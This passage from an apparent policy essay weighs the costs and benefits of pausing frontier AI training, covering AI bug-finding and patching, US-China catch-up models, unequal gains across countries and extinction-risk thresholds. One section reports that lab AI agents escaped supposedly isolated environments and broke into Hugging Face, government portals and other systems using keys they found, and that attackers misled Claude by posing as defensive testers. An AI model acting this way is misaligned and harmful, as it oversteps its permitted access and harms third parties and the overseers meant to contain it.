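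OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on repair. By June, its scanning tool had checked 30,000 codebases and automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). That count is weak evidence because it comes from the company's own automated tool. A smaller project is better documented. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers who send maintainers a finished patch with the report. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the first 64 pull requests. The projects had volunteered, so this share isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12 percent, but it suggests that maintainers need help with repairs more than they need reports.

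### What newer models add

In security, unlike in most office work, each new model seems to find a lot that the previous one missed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. HotHardware reports that Mozilla then patched 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 more in November.

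Nobody has published results for the older models with the newer models' budgets, so part of the increase may come from higher spending. But finding software flaws probably depends more on training new models than most other uses of AI do. If frontier training had stopped in February 2026, Mozilla would probably not know about most of those 271 flaws.

Attackers would probably not know about them either, unless they had a better model. How much a new model helps defenders therefore depends on who gets it first and how fast they can act on what it finds.

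GPT-6 Cyber also complicates the argument that defence needs frontier training. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. If OpenAI made Cyber by training an existing model further, as the name suggests, a limit on new frontier models could still allow better defensive ones. A hardwired pause would prevent this, because its chips couldn't do the extra training.

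### What attackers can do

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British government tests of AI's hacking ability. The National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. Each attempt cost about £65. No model finished the attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. According to HotHardware, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that Mythos Preview could complete both of the institute's complex attack simulations, which no earlier model had done.

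In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It got through a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In a test with 41 recent software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

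Defenders who can use the best closed models are still ahead of attackers who depend on open ones. If closed models stopped improving while open ones kept improving, that lead would disappear, probably in months rather than years.

Real-world attackers have not needed much of this ability so far, and defenders can fix some of the weaknesses they exploit without a frontier model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Woodward and Rogoyski stress that such campaigns have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems.

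### If everyone's training stops

Most attackers rent, steal or download frontier models rather than train them, and the group that attacked those 30 organisations used Anthropic's commercial product. Advocates of restraint can therefore reply that a limit on all frontier training would also keep attackers from getting more capable models, while defenders continued to repair code with the models they have.

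A freeze could even favour defenders, since repair is slower than discovery. Suppose each new model reveals 100 more flaws in a program and the maintainers can repair 10 a month. If a new model arrives every six months, they repair only 60 flaws in that time, and the backlog grows by 40 with each model. If a new model arrives once a year, they finish with two months to spare. If no new model arrives, they need ten months to remove everything existing models can find.

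The numbers are invented, but maintainers are struggling to keep up. Some have reportedly asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The company HackerOne paused a programme that paid people for finding flaws in open-source software because maintainers couldn't deal with them all, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). OpenAI's *daybreak securing the world* also describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of flaws found.

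Patches can help attackers because they show where the flaw was. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News, says AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline about a Moody's study. Anyone who hasn't yet installed a patch may therefore be worse off than before its release.

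Better models might also speed up repair, which would weaken the case for a freeze. GPT-6 Cyber's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 flaws, or about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA cites one account in which the model prepared patches for 948 potential issues, and another in which it developed attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, all of which their owners have since patched. If models can soon write patches that maintainers trust without much checking, the maintainers in the example might repair 20 flaws a month instead of 10. They could then keep up with a new model every six months.

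Skeptics can also answer that a freeze would not cover everyone. A government could train a model in secret, and doing so would take less computing power every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three annually, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in two years a hidden cluster could train a model as capable as today's best with a ninth of the compute. The compute needed would fall more slowly if the freeze also covered research. But defenders would have no warning of what a secret model could do, and they might first learn of it from an attack.

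The claim that limits would disarm defenders is a weak objection to a verified international freeze of about a year, but a much stronger objection to a freeze that is long or binds only some countries.

Defenders may have a harder time in biology. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned toxins could slip past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team worked with the software's developers on a patch, and the patched software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Neither the designs nor the patch required a frontier model. But defenders can't respond to a new pathogen as quickly as Mozilla can update a browser, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. A better model would speed up the design, but testing and manufacturing would still take most of the time.

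### Who may use the best models

Limits on access can disarm defenders more directly than limits on training. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August and reserved the more advanced model for the higher tier. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic lets customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 but gives them only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

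The companies have reason to vet defenders, because an attacker could pose as one. The group that misused Claude in 2025 told it the work was defensive testing. But small hospitals and unpaid software maintainers are less likely than banks to pass the vetting, and they have the least other help. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits for open-source security. Neither measure requires a new frontier model, so both could continue during a pause.

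Restricted access gives defenders a head start. Mythos Preview reached its first users in April, and the best open-weight model was still well behind the closed ones in late July, so the head start was at least three months. But at their recent rate, maintainers would in three months patch only about 300 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported.

### Breaches by the laboratories' own agents

In 2026 some of the attackers were the AI companies' own systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki, pulled US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Meta also said in August that its AI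 had hacked another company.

Skeptics who count the flaws repaired with frontier models as a benefit of continuing should also count these intrusions as a harm. The two are hard to compare because the intrusions happened, while a repaired flaw might never have led to an attack. Amodei thought, however, that the agents had done minimal damage.

Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face breach on poor containment rather than the models' capability. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed to be isolated. If they are right, companies could avoid most of this harm by testing more carefully, without slowing down much. But less skilled agents couldn't have found a way out, and containment mistakes have more serious consequences as models improve.

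Parrack estimates that the failures also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks.

### The United States and China

Skeptics also argue that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, American defenders will eventually face an adversary with better models than their own.

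Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that pacing would make AI safer and argues that the United States can do it without leaving itself open to Chinese attack, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under the pacing Parrack has in mind, companies would use less compute for research but continue to deploy AI. If China's total compute is one unit and each country used half a unit for research, the United States would have about 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have half a unit, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The United States could then run several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker.

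Running more copies of a model can't always make up for its being less capable. If the attackers' model can find a flaw that the defenders' model can't, nine copies of the defenders' model may all miss it, as earlier Claude models missed most of the flaws in Firefox. Parrack's argument works best if the two countries' models are about equally capable, so it matters how quickly China would catch up.

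ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has examined how much Chinese laboratories rely on following American ones. Judging by release dates, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. On this estimate, China recovers about half of that lead by distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have already proven and buy the same training data months later for much less.

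If American companies slowed down, the Chinese laboratories that copy them would slow down too. According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute or research methods would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. If companies kept developing models but released them later, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for models to copy.

The 13-month figure is inferred from how capabilities have grown with compute, not measured. An average also hides differences between fields. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States in coding agents, and coding is the skill most useful for hacking. America's lead in cyber security may therefore be shorter than seven months.

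In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets closer. If both countries' research speeds are constant and the follower was keeping pace before the halt:

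catch-up time = current lag × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. If learning accounts for 80 percent of its progress, *u* is 4 and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. If learning accounts for only half, *u* is 1 and catching up takes 8.3 months. Nobody has measured *u*. Gan chose its value to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that China would take about a year, so the model doesn't independently confirm that figure.

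A leader that slows its research without stopping may never lose its lead. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have equally good models. The leader initially uses half its compute for research, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. If the leader cut that share to 5 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a quota, its research would still run at 32 percent of full speed. Its lead would shrink, but the follower would not overtake it.

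Gan also finds that slowing down unilaterally can backfire. If the follower keeps racing, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk to the world overall. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up to models that are already very dangerous.

An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem but becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes each side's compute doubles every six months even while both comply. A follower that secretly resumed training at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

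To find out how long an agreement could last, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes the race. With a 32 percent chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so the country has no reason to cheat. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, and the countries must pay for more monitoring to keep the chance at 32 percent. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If both also committed to the same verified safety research, the agreement would last about 25 months.

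These dates depend on invented values, so they can't justify choosing a particular length for a treaty. An agreement that works in this model is also still risky, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two thirds of the time. The direction of the result is more credible than the dates, at least where chips keep accumulating.

How much cheating on a pause matters depends largely on what a country could do with a temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after the planned three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who gets there first, cheating gains the follower little. But a few months with a better hacking model could let a country break into an adversary's power grid or steal its model weights, and the adversary might not be able to undo the damage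 once it resumed training.

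## How the forgone benefits fall across countries

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Those two countries would therefore largely decide whether frontier training stopped, and other countries would share the loss with little say in the decision. Each country's loss would depend on whether it builds frontier models, supplies equipment for them, or only uses them, and on how many of its people can use AI.

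### Builders, suppliers and users

The countries that build frontier models would lose the most money, because they would give up the developers' future profits as well as the gains to their own users. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their treaty. But these countries would keep the best existing models and control who else may use them.

Countries that supply AI hardware would lose orders. Capital Economics expects a fall in AI investment to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States. Some poorer countries would lose orders too, since about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Suppliers' losses would depend on how much companies spend on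 hardware, which isn't closely tied to how useful the models are. A halt to making AI chips would hurt them most. The hardwired pause could even bring them extra orders for a few years, because owners would have to replace their old chips.

Rich countries that mainly use AI rather than build it would lose better tools but few profits. Some use it more than the countries that build it do. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 48.6 percent of working-age people in Norway and 48.4 percent in Ireland used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st. These countries can also lose access even if AI development isn't paused. The US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June required the company to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users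 from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

### How unequal the gains are now

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that nearly 70 percent of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but so do most of the world's people. In many low-income countries, the rate of use is close to 5 percent.

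The table combines the World Bank's report, its press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), and estimates from Fan and Nguyen's International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026). The World Bank's job figures cover low- and middle-income countries together.

| Measure | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
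|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 | Nearly 25% | 5.8% (upper), 4.7% (lower) | 0.7% |
| Value of the time AI saves, as a share of GDP (February 2026) | 4.2% | About 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Jobs it could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

AI could help nearly as large a share of workers in poor countries as in rich ones (last row), but workers in poor countries get little of that help so far (second row).

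To estimate the value of the time AI saves, Fan and Nguyen used samples of a million Claude conversations, matched to job tasks. Claude had estimated how long each task takes with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen scaled the hours saved up to all AI services and valued them at the local wage for each occupation. The total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their GDP, though other assumptions about the scaling give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. China is missing because Anthropic doesn't operate there.

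High-income countries get 96 percent of that value. Based on the shares in the table, these countries produce about 78 percent of the sample's GDP, so the size of their economies explains much but not all of the concentration.

The estimate for low-income countries is probably too low. Fan and Nguyen divide the world's AI use between countries in proportion to their use of Claude, but people in poor countries may prefer other services. Anthropic also withholds data on tasks for which only a few people in a country used Claude, which removes a larger share of the activity in countries with few users. Even if the true figure were three times as high, though, it would be only 0.3 percent of GDP.

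Within poor countries, the gains go mostly to a small professional class. In Tanzania, professionals are fewer than 5 percent of workers but receive almost all the measured time savings. In the United States, the savings are spread more widely, including to office and sales staff. The concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the three months before.

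Future gains may follow a different pattern. In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. That makes *a* 2.4 points for advanced economies and 0.8 points for developing ones. If half of the gains need new frontier training, a two-year pause would leave advanced economies 2.4 percent smaller than they would have been and developing economies 0.8 percent smaller.

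Advanced economies produce roughly 60 percent of world output, so they would bear about 80 percent of that loss in dollars. But a dollar matters more to a poor person. One way to allow for this is to treat losing 1 percent of income as equally bad for everyone, and to weight each country's percentage loss by its population. About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries and about 1.4 billion elsewhere. By this measure, developing countries would bear about 62 percent of the loss. If training dependence were only half as high there as in rich countries, their share would fall to about 45 percent.

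### What has worked in poorer countries

The trials in poor countries suggest that a good deal of the benefit comes from old or simple systems. Rori, a mathematics tutor, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. The World Bank cites a 2024 study from Ghana in which two half-hour sessions a week with Rori over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, for about five dollars a pupil. A pause on training wouldn't take this gain away, because the study can't have used a model newer than 2024. The same is true of PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers in Kenya. In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities, also reported in 2024, mothers with access to it learned more about health and sought care more often.

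In a third case, also from Kenya, an assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing and applying its advice. An average can hide this difference. If half the businesses gained 10 percent and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 5 percent, even though no business gained that amount.

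A newer model might help the other owners by giving advice specific enough for anyone to follow, but they might lack the money or customers to act on any advice. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with new owners and a current model in the same app.

Several other successes didn't involve general-purpose models. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560 each. In a 2020 study, Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers. Governments in lower-income countries also buy mostly predictive AI, which forecasts events or scores risks.

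These examples are probably better than average, because people tend to report successes. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care, according to the World Bank. Imported systems often fail. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training data. In Nigeria, a medical assistant recommended far too many laboratory tests because its recommendations reflected medical practice in rich countries.

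Developers can fix some of these problems by adapting a model with local data, so poor countries have a particular interest in whether a limit allows that. Suppose a government wants a model of its own for a local language, with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Scher and colleagues' treaty would require approval and monitoring for that training run. Fine-tuning an existing model of the same size on a billion tokens takes a thousandth of the computation. It would need no approval if inspectors counted only the computation used for fine-tuning. The hardwired pause would block both, except at its scientific preserves.

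Language may also increase training dependence in some poor countries. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages. Its *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose languages provide little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. People there might gain more from the next model than English speakers would. But the improvement may not require a frontier model. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.

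### Whether a pause would hold poor countries back

Skeptics of restraint can argue that poor countries need new discoveries most. These countries have more sickness and fewer doctors, and drug companies do little research on diseases whose sufferers can't pay. If AI made research much cheaper, these diseases could get more of it, and a pause would delay that.

The effect of a delay in drug discovery on treatment in poor countries depends on why patients there wait for new drugs. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, but most patients in Africa didn't get it until well into the 2000s. If patients are waiting for patents to expire or prices to fall, a drug discovered two years late will also reach them about two years late. The delay may make little difference if they are waiting because there are no clinics.

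Advocates of a pause can answer that it would give poor countries time to use cheap existing models. "They do not need large models or big data centers," says Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist. Many of these countries lack more basic things, which another two years of frontier training would do little to provide. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68 percent have no consistent internet access, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.

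Governments could also build power lines and train teachers without a pause in AI development, and Gill wants them to hurry. A pause would help only governments that used the extra time to do this work. Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy by the middle of 2026, although over 80 countries worldwide had one.

It is also uncertain whether rapid progress is widening the gap. Microsoft reports that it widened again in early 2026, with use at 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the South. The North's rate was therefore about 1.8 times the South's, compared with roughly twice in the earlier *AI Diffusion Report*, so the gap may be growing in percentage points but not as a ratio. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* quotes Anthropic's researchers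 as finding no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use ones were pulling away. The researchers thought income explained the differences well. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption* (Strauss, 2026) uses the same data to argue that it doesn't among middle-income countries. If Strauss is right, those countries may have more control over their use of AI than their income suggests.

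Poor countries can benefit from AI even if it widens the gap between them and rich countries. In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, the gains are three times as large in advanced economies, but developing economies still grow faster than they would without AI. Slowing AI progress in rich countries helps poor countries only if that progress harms them.

Ian Goldin argues in The Korea Times that the countries with the most to lose from the AI race may be those that aren't taking part. He doubts that poor countries can use AI to skip a stage of development, as they did with mobile phones, because AI is eliminating the repetitive work that helped other countries escape poverty. Call centres, one source of such work, employ more than 17 million people worldwide, and Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its population growth.

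The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI reduces outsourcing to developing countries. According to the World Bank, clients of one large freelance platform sent 39 percent fewer jobs to these countries in 2025, and the drop was sharpest in work that AI does well. Other studies found no effect on outsourcing, or suggest that AI could increase it by making outsourced workers more productive.

The next model could do more harm than good to a country that depends on call centres, and a pause would then spare that country a net loss. But existing models can already answer many calls, so if their benefits keep spreading during a pause, the job losses will too. Advocates of restraint who count those benefits must also count the job losses.

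### Sharing access and paying for the loss

African policy makers are enthusiastic about what AI could do for public services but worry that it will widen the digital divide, according to the World Bank. These attitudes don't show whether they would support a limit on frontier training. Such a limit would not affect their existing tools, but it could make the lead of the countries that own the best models permanent.

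Scher and colleagues' proposal gives other countries reason to worry about that. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, which might later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would face controls on chip exports, and perhaps sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join, even reluctant ones, and suggest offering them security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use".

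The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Many of them have complained ever since that the nuclear powers kept their weapons. An AI treaty would be fairer in one respect, because the leading countries would have to stop too, but they would still start the pause with most of the AI chips.

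Woodward and Rogoyski propose several protections for countries without a frontier developer, including negotiated guarantees of access, regional groups that pool their resources, and the ability to run models on domestic computers. They also recommend open-weight models as a hedge, since a foreign government can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Releasing open-weight models is the most reliable way to share access, but it conflicts with the purpose of many limits, because nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Sharing older models would avoid most of that conflict.

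None of these arrangements is in force. Another option would be to pay countries for what they lose, and the usual formula gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in Sub-Saharan Africa, and a fifth of that depends on training new frontier models. A two-year pause would then leave the region's output 0.32 percent lower, which is 6.4 billion dollars a year on an economy of about 2 trillion dollars. The 0.8 comes from an optimistic scenario for all developing countries, so the true loss would probably be smaller.

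Tutoring 100 million children at Rori's five dollars each would cost 500 million dollars a year, less than a tenth of that loss. Such a programme would probably work less well than the one in Ghana, and better mathematics would not make up for a delayed medicine. But the comparison suggests that a fund much smaller than the loss could do a lot of good with existing models. Finding the money might be harder, because aid budgets are drying up, as Goldin notes, and the countries most able to pay would themselves have lost income to the pause.

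## Weighing forgone benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on both these losses and the harm it might prevent. A few philosophers and economists have weighed the two in one calculation, asking how high a risk of human extinction the benefits of advanced AI could justify. Their answers range from well under 1 percent to 97 percent.

### Longer lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

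People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises average remaining lifespan when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

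This is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If success raised remaining lifespan only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The rule counts only total years of life, and Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die as well as for the chance that everyone does. The rule would therefore approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100, because the four survivors would live 5,600 years between them, while the hundred would otherwise have had only 4,000. Critics object that no society should kill nearly everyone to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom has replied to criticism of his framework by saying that he is working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse this view on its own. That is a fair answer to the charge that he recommends such a launch, but it also means that he doesn't think anyone should accept a 97 percent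 risk.

### How long to wait

The 97 percent threshold comes from a comparison between launching now and never launching. If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous each year, launching later is a third choice. Some people die during the wait, but the rest have a better chance of surviving the launch. The table shows the best delay according to Bostrom's formula if only years of life matter.

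| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls in risk are proportional, so a 10 percent fall reduces a risk of 50 percent to 45 percent. An early launch makes more sense if progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

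The 97 percent figure applies only if waiting doesn't make the launch safer. If it does, the risk worth taking is much lower. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year, or 3.4 percent if it halves every year.

Even these delays are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. But less than 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. His formula therefore gives three times the actual number of deaths during a short delay. With the actual rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, it would be best to wait until the risk was roughly 6 percent rather than 19 percent.

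The best delay also depends on how much people would gain from success. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise from 8 months to nearly 11 years if success gave people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400.

Medical progress made without superintelligence would also favour waiting. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and lose fewer lives than they would in ten years at today's death rates. An effective treatment for ageing would therefore strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence if narrow AI or existing models produced it, but weaken that case if only a new frontier model could find it.

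Bostrom would rather pause late than early. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the system quickly and then delaying full deployment by a few months or years. A halt to frontier training today would come before developers have such a system.

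He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, which is more secretive and more interested in destructive uses. He is least worried about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months, so such a pause wouldn't provide the delays of several years in much of the table.

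### Age and health

The best delay also differs from person to person. If the initial risk is 20 percent and halves each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of a little over three years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and five months for someone who expects to live another eight. People who are sick, poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

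Many governments and ethicists give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick may not live until the odds improve. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, which would favour a later launch because the old would have little left to gain while the young could still lose most of their lives. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

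These differences concern only self-interest. A grandmother with eight years left to live may prefer a long delay for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren may want a shorter one for her sake.

### More consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a far lower threshold. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build AI that can do all human work. The economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without this AI and by 30 percent a year if it is built and goes well, though the AI does not lengthen lives. In their main case, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent.

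That figure depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
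| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Most empirical estimates of risk aversion are above 1, so Growiec and Prettner prefer the lower rows. In those rows, faster growth makes little difference to the acceptable risk. At a risk aversion of 1.5, raising the growth rate under AI from 5 to 30 percent increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11 to 0.28 percent.

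Growiec and Prettner's result also differs from Bostrom's because they discount the future, giving each year 3 percent less weight than the year before. If Bostrom did the same in his simple choice between launching now and never launching, his threshold would fall from 97 to 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future.

A third difference is whether future people count. Bostrom leaves them out, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planner cares about humanity's whole future but discounts it. Someone who counted future people fully would accept almost any delay under discussion to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If humanity could otherwise last 500,000 years, that cut would save 5,000 years of human history on average. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003.

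### What a year of life is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) shows the trade-off in a simpler model. He values a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars, six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as permanently losing 6 percent of consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, and each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, it is worth using. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, that is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and people should stop at once.

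As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop using the AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times their consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes only 4.5 years, during which consumption grows 57 percent and the total risk reaches 4 percent.

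Jones's figure of six gives reason to doubt the 0.28 percent threshold. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that their main case values a year of life at about 430 times yearly consumption, or 17 million dollars for Jones's average American. If they had used six instead, the threshold would be about 16 percent, and with a risk aversion of 2 it would be about 8 percent instead of 0.001 percent. The tiny thresholds therefore come more from an implausibly high value of life than from the falling value of consumption.

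Jones finds that even a cautious society may accept a large extinction risk if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes, rather than only raising consumption. Both the gain and the loss are then in years of life, and another healthy year is still valuable to people who are already rich. This is the main reason Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

Jones's simple model doesn't include the option of waiting for safer AI. The economist Tom Houlden added it in 2024, along with some growth that doesn't depend on AI. Such growth makes a high risk harder to justify, because people who hold back AI still get richer. In rough terms, another year's pause is worthwhile if:

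risk removed in that year × 6 > growth given up in that year

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. Pausing for a year would then mean forgoing 8 percent of consumption, which is worthwhile only if the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 1.3 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by 2 points, and the best pause is about four years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the first year lowers it by 0.2 points, and a pause isn't worthwhile.

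### When waiting makes AI safer

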